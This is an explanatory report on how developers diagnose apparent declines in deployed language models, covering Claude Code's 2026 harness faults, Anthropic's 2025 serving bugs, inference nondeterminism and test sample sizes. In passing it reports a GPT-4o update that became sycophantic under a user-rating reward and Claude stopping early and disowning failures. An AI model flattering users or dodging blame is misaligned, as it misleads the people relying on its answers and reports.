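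Liang and colleagues checked 72 research and commercial tools, and in October 2026 they added the ones on OpenAI's and Anthropic's developer platforms. None had a feature to help developers work out which part of a change might have caused a difference in behaviour, or which part of the code or input was responsible. Tracing and ablation tools can still supply evidence on these questions, but the developer has to design the comparison.

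The evidence on wording is weaker. None of these studies repeated the older experiments on current models, so small phrasing tricks that mattered in 2023 may matter much less now. The observed agents were also small projects, mostly for a university course. Developers of a commercial agent that works for hours have far more to read, and probably more places to look for the fault.

### How often the guesses are right

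The interview studies recorded what developers believed and how confident they felt, but not whether they were right. Checking that requires a case where someone other than the developer can establish the answer. The closest evidence comes from image recognition, where researchers can test a guess on new images.

Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, gave 15 people groups of photographs on which a model often failed to spot an object. For each group, the participants described the kind of picture they thought was causing trouble, such as stop signs in snow. The researchers then found new pictures that matched the description and measured the performance gap:

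gap = accuracy on all pictures of the object − accuracy on the pictures described

A guess counted as correct if the model performed worse on the cases the guess described than it did overall, by more than a chosen threshold. For example, with a threshold of 20 percentage points, a guess that the model misses stop signs in snow would be correct if the model detected 70% of stop signs overall but 33% of those in snow, a gap of 37 points. The guess would be wrong if the model detected 65% in snow, no matter how many failures in snow the participant had seen.

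Participants made 180 guesses about 40 groups. Some groups came from two algorithms that cluster similar failures, and the rest were random samples of errors. People guessed correctly more often with the algorithms' help, but still not reliably. They also often disagreed with each other about what to conclude from the same pictures.

The study found no significant association between how many pictures in a group fitted a participant's description and whether the description was correct. A participant could find a theme that matched nearly all the failures, but the model might do just as well on other pictures with that theme. Developers who look only at failures can't detect this, because they don't see the pictures the model got right.

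This is only indirect evidence about language models. The participants had to say where a model failed, which is easier than saying why. Even if a developer correctly guessed that an assistant fails on photographed labels, the cause could still be the harness, the vendor's servers or the model's ability to read images. Developers are probably no better at finding the cause, since they have fewer cases and no known answers to check against, but Johnson and colleagues didn't test this.

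### The winter-break hypothesis

In late November 2023, ChatGPT users began to complain that GPT-4 was getting lazy, leaving code unfinished and telling people to fill in the rest. OpenAI replied on X on December 7 that it hadn't updated the model since November 11 and that the behaviour wasn't intentional. It later added that a model can behave worse on only some prompts, and that customers and staff may take a long time to notice.

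Some users suggested that the model was taking a winter break. ChatGPT's system prompt included the current date, and the model had learned from text by people who tend to slow down in December, so it may have picked up the habit. The idea treats the model rather like a person, but unlike "the model is lazy", it predicted that changing the date would change the answers.

The developer Rob Lynch used the API to test whether the date in the system prompt affected the length of GPT-4 Turbo's answers. Lynch sent the model the same programming task with two system prompts, one giving a date in May and the other a date in December, and collected 477 answers to each. The May answers averaged 4,298 characters and the December answers 4,086, about 5% fewer. In a standard statistical test, the probability of seeing a difference that large by chance was less than one in four million.

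Lynch tested this complaint more carefully than most complaints are tested. Lynch changed only the date in the prompt, ran the test hundreds of times and measured the length of the answers, which a computer can count. But the test used only one task and one pair of dates. Small edits to a prompt can change the length of the answers for reasons unrelated to what the edits mean, so the test also needed to compare, say, May with June. If those answers also differed in length by 5%, the effect would not be specific to December.

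Ian Arawjo, a researcher who helped build the prompt-testing tool ChainForge, tried to reproduce the result and found no significant difference. That weakens the claim, though how much depends on how many answers he collected. Lynch's figures imply that individual answers varied by about 630 characters around their average, so a repeat would need roughly 140 answers for each date to have an 80% chance of detecting the same effect.

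Even if the effect was real, it couldn't explain much of the complaint. People were angry about answers that stopped halfway, and an answer that is 5% shorter may still be complete. The complaints also began in November. Lynch's experiment tested whether a date affects the length of answers, but many people took it to explain why ChatGPT had become lazy.

OpenAI released a new preview of GPT-4 Turbo on January 25, 2024, and said it was intended to reduce "laziness". The company evidently accepted that the symptom existed but didn't publish a cause, so the winter-break hypothesis wasn't properly refuted.

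### When a new model seems to get worse

Similar complaints have followed later releases. In September 2026, within days of GPT-6 Astra's launch, early praise gave way to claims that OpenAI had secretly weakened the model, according to the Chinese technology news report *OpenAI着手修复GPT-6 Astra降智问题* (快科技, 2026). Users' theories included a shortage of computing power, deliberate limits and routing to cheaper models. Chinese-speaking users were reportedly the worst affected.

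The report relies on forum complaints and quotes no statement from OpenAI. Its headline says that the company had begun to fix the problem, but the evidence is that some users noticed a partial improvement with a new version of the ChatGPT and Codex software. New software can change the context a model receives without changing the model, and people who have just installed a supposed fix are inclined to see an improvement. The model may still have been weakened, but this evidence doesn't confirm it.

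Such a complaint has at least four possible explanations, and more than one can be true. One is that the vendor may have changed something. OpenAI's changelog shows that the system behind a model name can change.

Users may also have moved on to harder tasks. Suppose a model succeeds on 95% of easy tasks and 50% of hard ones. If 80% of a developer's tasks are easy at first, the model will succeed 86% of the time. Encouraged, the developer raises the share of hard tasks to half, and the success rate falls to 72.5% even though the model hasn't changed. One programmer in the 2024 interviews described this habit of seeing what a model could do and then pushing it further.

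Expectations can rise even when the tasks stay the same. An answer that impressed people at first can soon seem ordinary, and its mistakes become more noticeable. Criteria drift makes this plausible, although the clearest examples in Shankar and colleagues' study were of people becoming more lenient.

Chance can also produce a lot of complaints. If a model fails at random on 10% of requests and each user sends 20 requests a day, about 4% of users will see five or more failures on any given day, at least two and a half times the average of two. Over a five-day week, about one user in five will have at least one such day. With a large user base, that is enough for many forum posts, and users who have a normal week have no reason to post.

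A developer who saved old requests and answers can separate these explanations fairly well.

| Explanation | Old requests, run again many times | Old answers, graded again among new ones without labels |
|---|---|---|
| A real change | Results are worse than before | Old answers still get better grades |
| Harder tasks | Results are as good as before | Old and new answers to the same requests get similar grades |
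| Raised expectations | Results seem worse than the old grades suggest | Old answers get lower grades than they did originally |
| Chance | The decline disappears | No lasting difference |

The developer has to resend the old requests through the same route, with the same context and settings, or the comparison will also reflect changes in the harness. Even then, a worse result suggests only that something behind the API changed, and detecting a small change takes a statistical test.

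Most of the people complaining about GPT-6 Astra probably had no such record. 快科技 pointed them to an unofficial web page instead. Users gave the model three random challenges and pasted the replies into the page, which tried to identify the model from patterns in the random numbers it produced. This is a reasonable way to look for a substituted model, since models do show such patterns. But 快科技's report gives no error rate for the test, and the same model running with less reasoning effort might pass it. A user who had bought access through a reseller also couldn't tell from a failed test whether OpenAI or the reseller had switched the model.

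According to the same report, complaints of this kind appear within days of nearly every major release. If so, they are weak evidence about any particular release, because they would probably have appeared even if the vendor had changed nothing. The claim that one group of users fared much worse than others would be more informative, since chance and rising expectations should affect everyone. To check it, someone would have to send identical requests from accounts in different regions over the same few days and compare the answers.

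## Faults in the software around the model

Many developers reported that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, got worse in March and April 2026. This reported decline is much better documented than the one in GPT-6 Astra, because one user had two months of detailed logs and Anthropic eventually published its own account. Anthropic traced the complaints to three changes in the harness, none of which altered a model's weights.

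### How a harness changes behaviour

Because the harness supplies the context and the settings, the same model can seem careful in one product and careless in another.

Reasoning effort is the simplest example. A lower level shortens the model's thinking and, according to Anthropic's *Effort*, also means "fewer and terser tool calls", so a coding agent may open fewer files before it changes one. The default level can also drop when a developer switches models, as it does from high on earlier Opus models to medium on Claude Opus 5.5. *Reasoning effort, not tool access, buys first-try reliability in agentic code generation* (Mehta, 2026) found that effort mattered more than extra tools for getting working code on the first attempt, though the study was observational.

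The harness also controls what information the model receives. After each tool call, it sends the conversation back to the model, including the model's earlier reasoning, and the model can't use anything the harness leaves out. Some harness faults produce no error. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, if a harness switches thinking on or off between a tool call and its result, the API silently disables thinking for that request.

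Tools can also mislead a model. In a Hacker News thread about Claude Code, one developer reported trying the Zed code editor's agent and finding that no leading model could use its editing tool reliably. The developer said the tool made edits in a separate branch of the conversation and then removed the evidence from the main one, and that the models attributed the mistakes to a weaker assistant. To a user, the model would simply have seemed bad at editing.

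The wording of the system prompt can also have side effects. Anthropic's *Steering thinking* lists system prompt guidance among the things that affect how much Claude thinks, so a line added to shorten answers could also make Claude think less.

### Laurenzo's GitHub issue

On April 2, 2026, Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chipmaker AMD, filed an issue on Claude Code's GitHub page saying Claude could no longer be trusted with complex engineering. Reporters connected the issue's username to her through LinkedIn, according to PC Gamer's *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'*.

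The data came from another developer, Ben Vanik, who also built the tools for analysing it. Claude Opus 4.6 did the analysis and wrote the text, which Vanik posted separately as benvanik (2026), *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows*. The analysis covers 6,852 session files from January 30 to April 1, containing 234,760 tool calls and 17,871 blocks of thinking. Most of the work was low-level programming, such as compilers and graphics drivers.

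| Measure | Jan 30–Feb 12 | Feb 13–Mar 7 | Mar 8–23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| File reads per edit | 6.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Edits to files Claude had not recently read | 6.2% | 24.2% | 33.7% |
| Visible self-corrections per 1,000 tool calls | 8.2 | 15.9 | 21.0 |
| Interruptions by the user per 1,000 tool calls | 0.9 | 1.9 | 5.9 |

These counts are better evidence than an impression that Claude had become lazy. They also fit the damage Vanik saw in the code, where Claude inserted new lines between a function and the comment describing it.

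Measuring how much Claude was thinking was harder because Claude Code began hiding the text of that thinking on March 5, and by March 12 none of it reached the logs. But each thinking block still had a signature, a long string of encrypted text. In the 7,146 blocks that had both, signature length and text length had a correlation of 0.971, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship, so the analysis used signature length to estimate the length of the missing text. The estimated median was about 2,200 characters up to February 8, 720 in late February and 600 after March 12.

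Anthropic's current documentation supports this method. The signature is an encrypted copy of the full reasoning, so more reasoning should make it longer. But the visible text is only a summary, so the estimates don't give the length of the full reasoning. Vanik also couldn't check whether the relationship still held once the text had disappeared.

The comparison over time has bigger problems. Judging by the table's percentages, the first period contains only about 1,160 edits, while the last contains about 14,900. Claude had deleted Vanik's January logs, which held much of his work. He also went from running one to three sessions at a time in February to running five to ten or more across ten projects in early March.

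Some of the more dramatic figures are unreliable. The analysis reports that Vanik's API requests rose 80-fold, from 1,498 in February to 119,341 in March, but most of February's requests are probably missing from the data. The analysis also counts 5,608 prompts in February, and a prompt normally triggers at least one request.

Vanik had also written a script that caught phrases Claude used when trying to stop early or disown a failure. It fired 173 times in the 17 days after March 8 and never before, but he built it only after the trouble began. Searching the February transcripts for the same phrases would have given a fair comparison.

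The text attributes almost every symptom to shallow thinking, but the logs show only that the symptoms and the shorter thinking appeared over roughly the same weeks. It ends with a first-person plea for Anthropic to restore Claude's "ability to think". The plea adds no evidence beyond the logs, and it comes just after a statement that Claude can't tell how deeply it is thinking.

### Cherny's replies

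Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team explained on GitHub and Hacker News that hiding the text changed only what users saw, not how Claude thought. He said it also made Claude Code faster, because it no longer had to wait for a summary. The stored transcripts therefore lacked the text, and Cherny suggested that when Claude analysed them, it wrongly concluded that no thinking had taken place.

Anthropic's documentation now describes how to tell whether Claude skipped thinking or its thinking text is hidden. When the text is hidden, the response still contains an empty thinking block with a signature, but there is no block when Claude skipped thinking.

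However, Cherny's explanation didn't account for the analysis's estimate that thinking had fallen by two-thirds by late February, when the text was still visible. For that fall, he pointed to two other changes. On February 9, with the launch of Opus 4.6, Anthropic had switched Claude Code to adaptive thinking, in which the model determines how much to think about each request. On March 3 (March 4 in Anthropic's later account), the company had lowered the default effort to medium, which was too late to explain the February fall.

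Cherny advised users who wanted more thinking to set effort to high. Raising the effort setting seems to have been enough for some. One user had not noticed the new default and lost about a day's work to it, then set effort to the maximum and reported no bad sessions afterwards.

Others replied that they had been using high effort all along, and one of them submitted five sessions for Anthropic to inspect. A few hours later, Cherny reported that telemetry (the usage data Claude Code sends to Anthropic) showed high effort on every request, so the default could not be the cause. He also found from the transcripts that Claude had done no reasoning on the turns where it invented a version number, part of a commit ID and a list of software packages. The turns with deep reasoning were correct.

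That is surprising at high effort, where Claude "will almost always think", according to AWS's *Adaptive thinking*. But Cherny didn't report how many turns without reasoning came out right. If many did, the missing reasoning would be a weaker explanation.

While his team investigated, he suggested turning off adaptive thinking to force a fixed amount of reasoning. One user said this made a huge difference, but the user who had submitted the sessions tried it and soon posted new failures. Skipped reasoning was probably not the whole problem, then, though a few failures aren't enough to tell whether the change had helped.

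### Anthropic's postmortem

In an April 23 postmortem, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, Anthropic listed three changes that had affected Claude Code and two related products, and said the API was unaffected.

The first was the lower default effort. At high effort, Opus 4.6 sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort was much faster on most tasks and slightly less intelligent, so the company switched the default to medium on March 4 and told users through a message in the program. After users complained, Anthropic made the setting more prominent, but most users stayed on medium. It reversed the change on April 7.

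The second was a bug. Anthropic's servers temporarily keep a processed copy of each conversation so that the next request takes less processing. If a user leaves a session idle for too long, the copy expires and the servers have to process the whole conversation again. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints*, Cherny said that in a 900,000-token conversation, the first message after a break could use up a significant share of a user's allowance.

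On March 26, Anthropic tried to reduce this cost by deleting Claude's older reasoning when a user returned after more than an hour. Claude Code was supposed to do this once, but it had the API keep only the latest block of reasoning on every later request in that session. Claude could still see what it had done but less and less of why, so it repeated itself and made odd choices. If the user sent a message while Claude was using a tool, even the reasoning from the current task disappeared.

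The same bug probably made users' allowances run out faster, which users had reported as a separate problem. Each deletion changed the conversation, so it no longer matched the copy stored on the servers. Anthropic fixed the bug on April 10.

The third change was to the system prompt. Opus 4.7 tended to be wordy, so when Anthropic released the model on April 16, it told Claude to write no more than 25 words between tool calls. The prompt also limited final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more detail. Anthropic later removed individual lines from the prompt and tested the effect of each. On one evaluation, the length limits lowered results by 3% for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic removed the limits on April 20.

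Some users thought this list was incomplete. InfoQ reported complaints on Reddit that Claude Code was sending tasks to Haiku, a smaller and cheaper model, more often than people expected, and that users could see this only in the detailed logs. Another Reddit user said that instructions to be brief were still in the prompt after April 20. That user wrote a script to counter five supposed faults at once and got better results. InfoQ took this as support for Anthropic's account of the length limits, but the improvement could have come from any of the five corrections.

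### Why it looked like one decline

Different users met the three changes at different times, or not at all.

| User | Mar 4–25 | Mar 26–Apr 7 | Apr 7–10 | Apr 10–16 | Apr 16–20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default effort, always starts new sessions | Less thinking | Less thinking | Unaffected | Unaffected | Length limits |
| High effort, returns to old sessions | Unaffected | Lost reasoning | Lost reasoning | Unaffected | Length limits |
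| Default effort, returns to old sessions | Less thinking | Both | Lost reasoning | Unaffected | Length limits |
| Own harness, using the API | Unaffected | Unaffected | Unaffected | Unaffected | Unaffected |

Only the first two changes overlapped, for about 12 days. But on a forum, where few people mention their settings or how old their sessions are, the complaints would have looked like one long, inconsistent decline. Raising the effort would have helped the first user in March but not the second, who could have concluded that effort was irrelevant. By April 16, users could also blame a new model, Opus 4.7, but switching back to Opus 4.6 would not have removed the length limits, which applied to both.

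Anthropic began investigating in early March but at first couldn't distinguish the reports from the usual variation in feedback. Its tests fell short in a different way for each change. Anthropic knew from the tests that lower effort reduced performance, and accepted the loss. InfoQ's statement that internal testing caught none of the three problems is therefore wrong about the effort change. Performance can fall only slightly on average but a lot on the hardest tasks, and people who use an agent for difficult engineering would notice this most.

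The bug got past code reviews, automated tests and staff who used the product every day. It appeared only in sessions left idle, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. One ran only inside Anthropic. The other, a change to how Claude Code displayed thinking, happened to suppress the bug in most command-line sessions. After Anthropic began looking for the cause, it took the company more than a week to find it.

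Idle sessions are a normal part of many people's work, although Anthropic called them a "corner case". Willison (2026) wrote that he had 11 such sessions open and estimated that he spent more time in old sessions than in new ones. In the Hacker News discussion of *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, another developer described planning a task with Claude, leaving it to run and often coming back more than an hour later. A test that always starts a new session would not cover this kind of use.

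The length limits had passed several weeks of testing because the original evaluations were too narrow. A drop of this size is also hard to detect. If a model normally solves 70% of tasks and a new prompt lowers that to 67%, a simple comparison needs roughly 3,750 runs with each prompt for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Testing both prompts on the same tasks can reduce that number, but few developers outside Anthropic could afford to do this for every line of a prompt. Anthropic has since promised to run a broad set of evaluations on each model whenever it changes Claude Code's system prompt, and to have more of its staff use the public version.

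### How well the outside diagnosis held up

Vanik's analysis and his later comments made several claims that can be compared with Anthropic's account.

| Outside claim | Anthropic's account | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code had got worse at complex work | Three changes had reduced its quality | Right |
| Claude was thinking less | The default effort fell on March 4 | Right for users on the default |
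| The decline followed the hiding of thinking text | Hiding the text had no effect on thinking | Probably blamed the wrong change |
| Shallow thinking explained the worsening in late March | From March 26, a bug deleted earlier reasoning | Missed a second cause |
| Anthropic was rationing thinking when its servers were busy | Anthropic never intentionally degrades its models | Unproven |

The third claim is an easy mistake to make because Claude Code began hiding the text on March 5, a day after it lowered the default effort. A decline caused by one change could therefore look like a result of the other.

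The logs may contain a trace of the bug. User interruptions rose from 5.9 per 1,000 tool calls during March 8–23 to 11.4 during March 24–April 1. The analysis treated this as part of the same decline. Comparing sessions that had sat idle for over an hour with those that had not might have revealed the bug, but nobody outside Anthropic had a reason to make that comparison.

The analysis and Anthropic's postmortem differ most on February. InfoQ found that Anthropic's three causes closely matched the symptoms in the analysis, but about three-quarters of the drop in file reads per edit came before the first change in the postmortem. Reads per edit fell from 6.6 to 2.0 in total, and had already reached 3.2 by the week of February 23.

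The arrival of Opus 4.6 with adaptive thinking is the most likely explanation. The baseline of 2,200 characters comes from January 30 to February 8, and Cherny dated the change to February 9. The January sessions, at least, must have used an older model, because Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February. A new model might read fewer files and think more briefly without being worse, or it might be worse at this kind of programming. Running the same earlier tasks on both models, with adaptive thinking on and off, could have distinguished these possibilities from changes in Vanik's own work. The postmortem doesn't mention adaptive thinking.

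It is also unclear whether the March 4 change affected Vanik. In the Hacker News thread, he wrote that thinking had been at about a tenth of its former depth for a month, even with effort at the maximum and adaptive thinking off. His own analysis puts the figure at roughly a quarter. If he used those settings throughout March, the new default never applied to him. The postmortem would then confirm that Claude Code got worse for many people but explain little of the decline in the logs that made his complaint famous.

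Anthropic's three changes also don't explain the first obvious failure reported by the user who submitted the five sessions. That user had always used high effort and dated the failure to March 20, six days before the bug. A single invented commit ID could be an ordinary mistake, but the postmortem also omits Cherny's own finding about turns without reasoning.

Vanik attributed the remaining decline to hidden limits on subscribers, which he believed varied with the load on Anthropic's servers. The evidence for this is weak. If load were the cause, Claude should have thought more outside US working hours, but after March 8 the estimated median amount of thinking was 18% lower during those hours. The argument in the analysis is instead that thinking had become more variable, with an 8.8-fold difference between the highest and lowest hours, up from 2.6-fold before. But that increase depends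 on two early-morning hours with only 13 and 50 blocks of thinking, and without them the difference is still 2.6-fold.

The suspicion had some basis, however. Anthropic told Fortune that demand had "stretched" its infrastructure, particularly at peak hours (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline*). Two of the three changes were meant to save time or computing work. But a company can be short of computing power without secretly reducing how much its model thinks, and Anthropic denies degrading its models on purpose.

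One developer who used Claude through a different harness said it had become unusable there too, and concluded that the harness was not at fault. That would contradict Anthropic's statement that the API was unaffected, but it was one person's impression. A much better test would have been to send the same tasks through a subscription and through the API with identical settings. Another commenter asked Vanik whether he had made this comparison, and nobody in the thread posted one.

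Other outside measurements were less informative than they sounded. Nolan cites the security company Veracode, which found that Opus 4.7 introduced a vulnerability in 52% of coding tasks, compared with 51% for Opus 4.1 and 50% for Sonnet 4.5, both older models. This is hardly evidence of a sudden decline. The head of TrustedSec, another security firm, said his team had measured a 47% drop in code quality, but Nolan doesn't explain how the team combined defects, security issues and completed tasks into one number.

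### What only Anthropic could know

Outsiders could have found more than they did, because Claude Code runs on the user's computer and sent the effort level, the instruction to delete reasoning and the system prompt from there. Vanik had already used a proxy, a program that sits between Claude Code and the API, to inspect Anthropic's responses. Anyone who also recorded the outgoing requests and compared them with older ones they had saved would probably have found all three changes. Some users had found the system prompt in Claude Code's files and edited it.

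But those requests would not have shown which change was causing the problem. Anthropic could see how settings and complaints varied across its users, and it could test the prompt line by line on a large set of tasks. Only its staff knew about the internal experiment that was interfering with their attempts to reproduce the bug. They could also check whether anything on the servers had changed how much Claude thought in February, which users can't determine from logs on their own computers.

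Anthropic said the fixes were possible because users had sent feedback or posted specific, reproducible examples. Rajesh Jethwa, chief technology officer of the consultancy Digiterre, welcomed the postmortem but told LeadDev that it appeared roughly seven weeks after the first problem. For most of that time, developers were changing their own prompts and settings without knowing what Anthropic had changed.

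## Faults in serving and changes of model

The Claude Code faults of 2026 were in the harness, and Anthropic said its API was unaffected. In August 2025, the faults were in the servers behind the API. Some of them were producing worse text, although the models' weights had not changed. Developers have to detect such faults by comparing answers, which is hard because even servers that are working correctly give different answers to identical requests.

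### Why identical requests get different answers

Some of this variation is deliberate, because the serving software draws tokens at random. Setting the temperature to 0 should remove this randomness by making the software choose the most likely token every time. In a test described in its September 2025 article *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, Thinking Machines Lab gave a large Qwen model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

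The cause is rounding. Computers store a limited number of digits, so the order of an addition can change its result. With three significant digits, (1000 + 4) + 4 gives 1000 because rounding removes each 4, but 1000 + (4 + 4) gives 1010. A server processes many customers' requests together in a batch, and it adds numbers in whatever order is fastest for a batch of that size. The size depends on how busy the server is, so other people's traffic affects the rounding in everyone's answers. Usually this makes no visible difference, but when two tokens are almost equally likely, it can determine which one the model picks, and every later token depends on that choice.

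Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the calculations so that the order of additions no longer depended on the batch, and all 1,000 answers came out the same. The change made the server slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 short requests took 42 seconds instead of 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes adding the same method to SGLang, a serving program that anyone can run. People who host their own models can have repeatable answers if they accept a slower server, but customers of an API can have them only if the vendor offers them.

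A single changed answer is therefore no evidence that the vendor has changed anything. It is also no evidence of lower quality, since there is no particular reason for rounding to favour wrong answers. But rounding can still change an individual result, so the clinic's assistant could get a dose right in the morning and wrong in the afternoon with the same photograph, prompt and weights. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found the largest effects in reasoning models, where a tiny early difference can change the reasoning that follows.

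### Anthropic's three bugs

After weeks of complaints about Claude, Anthropic published a postmortem on September 17, 2025, in which it described three unrelated bugs.

| Bug | Models and dates | Share of requests |
|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | Sonnet 4, Aug 5–Sep 4 | 0.8% at first, 16% in the worst hour |
| Corrupted output | Opus 4 and 4.1, Aug 25–28; Sonnet 4, Aug 25–Sep 2 | Not published |
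| Faulty choice of tokens | Haiku 3.5 and possibly some Sonnet 4, from late August to early September; Opus 3 until Sep 12 | Not published |

The routing bug began when Anthropic was preparing servers that could handle a million tokens of context, and some short requests went to those servers by mistake. On August 29, a routine change to how Anthropic spread requests across its servers sent many more short requests there. Two days later, the misrouted share peaked at 16% of Sonnet 4 requests, a figure that InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) also gives.

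*A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), an unofficial summary, explains that the damage was uneven because the routing was "sticky". Once the wrong server had answered one message, it was likely to answer the rest of the conversation. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code in this period had at least one message misrouted. Some of them would have had problems throughout a session while a colleague with the same settings saw nothing wrong.

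Misrouting was much less common for customers who bought Sonnet 4 through other companies. The misrouted share of requests peaked at 0.18% on Amazon Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004% on Google Cloud's Vertex AI. At the end of August, a developer could have tested for a serving fault by sending the same requests to Anthropic and Google many times. Worse answers from Anthropic alone would have suggested that its servers were at fault, since the prompt and the model were the same.

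The corrupted output came from a wrong setting on servers that use TPUs, Google's AI chips. The setting occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that rarely belong in the text. An answer to a question in English might contain Thai or Chinese characters, and code written by the model might contain an obvious syntax error.

The third bug was in the step that discards all but the most likely tokens before the software draws one. Anthropic used a fast, approximate version of this step. A fault in the compiler, the program that translates code for the TPUs, sometimes made this version return completely wrong tokens, but only with certain batch sizes and model configurations. A workaround from December 2024 hid the fault until Anthropic removed the workaround in August. The fault then came and went depending on which calculations ran before or after the step and whether debugging tools were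 on. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. Anthropic eventually switched to the exact version of the step, which was slightly less efficient.

Anthropic gave several reasons for taking so long to find the three bugs. Its evaluations didn't detect the decline in quality, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported. The bugs also overlapped and produced different symptoms on different hardware, so engineers couldn't trace the complaints to a single cause. When complaints jumped on August 29, nobody immediately connected them with that day's routing change.

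Anthropic's early statements were also incomplete. The log on its status page, *Model output quality* (2025), listed two bugs on September 9 and described both as resolved. On September 12 Anthropic added Opus 3 to the affected models, and the postmortem five days later raised the number of bugs to three. According to a timeline by FAUN.dev, the routing fix did not reach all of Amazon Bedrock until September 18, the day after Anthropic closed the incident. Few requests were still being misrouted by then, but a developer who read "resolved" on September 9 and went back to rewriting prompts would have ruled out the servers too early.

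### OpenAI's search for a fault in Codex

OpenAI faced similar complaints that autumn about Codex, its coding agent. In *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*, Tibo (2025) reported for the Codex team that it had found several small problems, along with changes in how people used the product, but no single large problem that could explain a steady decline.

The team evaluated each type of hardware and found slightly worse results on some older machines. Its statistical models of whether users came back from one hour to the next gave some support to the finding. OpenAI removed the machines. Another bug, in the code that restricts which tokens the model may produce, affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions and could make an answer switch from English to Korean mid-sentence.

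That would have looked to a user just like Anthropic's corrupted output, although the two bugs were in different companies' code and had different causes. Foreign characters in an English answer are good evidence of a serving fault, but they don't show which fault caused them.

Codex also summarises a conversation when it runs out of room, then continues from the summary. This happened in more sessions over time, and OpenAI's evaluations confirmed that performance fell with each summary. Users were also connecting more tools. Both trends could lower the average quality of sessions even if the model and the servers stayed the same.

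OpenAI's list was probably incomplete too. *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, by a developer writing as johnzfitch, traced another fault to a security measure that ran before the Codex program started. The measure first shipped on October 1, 2025, a month before OpenAI's report. OpenAI had evaluated every version from 0.40 onwards, including the faulty one, 0.43. The developer reported the fault with benchmarks on January 8, 2026, and a fix followed the next day. This is the developer's own account and doesn't establish how many users had the problem. Still, tests on OpenAI's machines could easily miss a fault that depends on how someone's computer is set up.

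### When training changes the model

Vendors also replace the model's weights. They usually announce this, but the announcement may leave out the effect that users notice, sometimes because the vendor doesn't know about it.

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. In the release notes, OpenAI said the update would improve problem-solving in science and mathematics and subtly change how the model responded. Users found that the model had become sycophantic, meaning it flattered them and agreed with them even when they were wrong. OpenAI first adjusted the system prompt, then began restoring the previous version on April 28.

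In a postmortem on May 2, OpenAI traced the problem to training. Reinforcement learning adjusts a model towards answers that earn a higher score, called a reward. For this update, OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People tend to like agreeable answers, and OpenAI believed the new reward had weakened the main one, which had been limiting sycophancy. Several other changes that had each looked useful alone may also have contributed.

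The update had passed OpenAI's standard evaluations, and users in a trial had preferred it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no evaluation for sycophancy to weigh against the good results, and it released the update. A developer's own tests could easily have the same gap. If the clinic's test questions all ask for a dose, a sycophantic model may answer every one correctly. The fault would appear only when a nurse suggests a wrong dose, such as "that's 12 ml, right?", and the model agrees.

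In April 2026 a Google engineer noticed that Codex kept putting the word "goblin" into code comments and variable names. Vaughan (2026) reports in *The Goblin Incident* that OpenAI traced this to a reward for a "nerdy" personality, which had affected its models from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.5. The word also appeared for developers who had never selected that personality, and their own prompts would not have explained it.

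### The prime-number study

The best-known early study of such changes, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), compared how accurately the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 judged whether certain numbers were prime. Accuracy fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, and many people took this as proof that GPT-4 was getting worse.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, noticed that all 500 numbers in the test were prime. They also tried composite numbers and concluded that the March version nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always answered "composite". On a test containing only primes, the first habit gives a score close to 100% and the second a score close to zero, though neither requires any ability to recognise a prime. The test showed that the model's behaviour had changed, but not that it had lost a capability.

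They made a similar point about the study's programming test, in which the share of answers that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%. The June version had started putting formatting marks around its code, and the test counted these as errors without checking whether the code was correct. A product that ran the model's answers directly would still have broken, but its developer would only have needed to strip out the marks, which is much easier than finding a better model.

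Chen, Zaharia and Zou later repeated the number test with equal numbers of primes and composites, and accuracy fell from 84% for the March version to 51% for the June version. A model that always answers "prime" would score 50% on that set, so the March version could probably distinguish primes from composites to some extent. The researchers attributed part of the fall to the June version being less likely to reason step by step when asked. This is again a change in behaviour, and a different prompt might have reversed it.

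The study is also weak evidence of secret changes. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) points out that OpenAI openly offered the two as separate versions.

### How many runs it takes

The most direct way to detect a decline is to run a fixed set of test tasks regularly. The set should include cases that call for different answers, such as safe and unsafe doses. Otherwise a model can score well by always giving the same answer, as happened in the prime-number test. The set also needs far more tasks than most developers would probably guess.

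Suppose an assistant succeeds on 90% of tasks and the developer wants to detect a fall to 87%. If each version gets its own random sample of tasks, the number of runs needed for each is approximately

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two success rates. The 1.96 sets the chance of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real fall. The square of their sum is about 7.85. The part in brackets measures how much results vary by chance, and comes to 0.09 + 0.1131 = 0.2031. Multiplying this by 7.85 and dividing by the square of the difference between the rates, 0.03², gives about 1,770 runs per version, or 3,540 in all. Because the difference is squared, detecting a fall half as large takes about four times as many runs.

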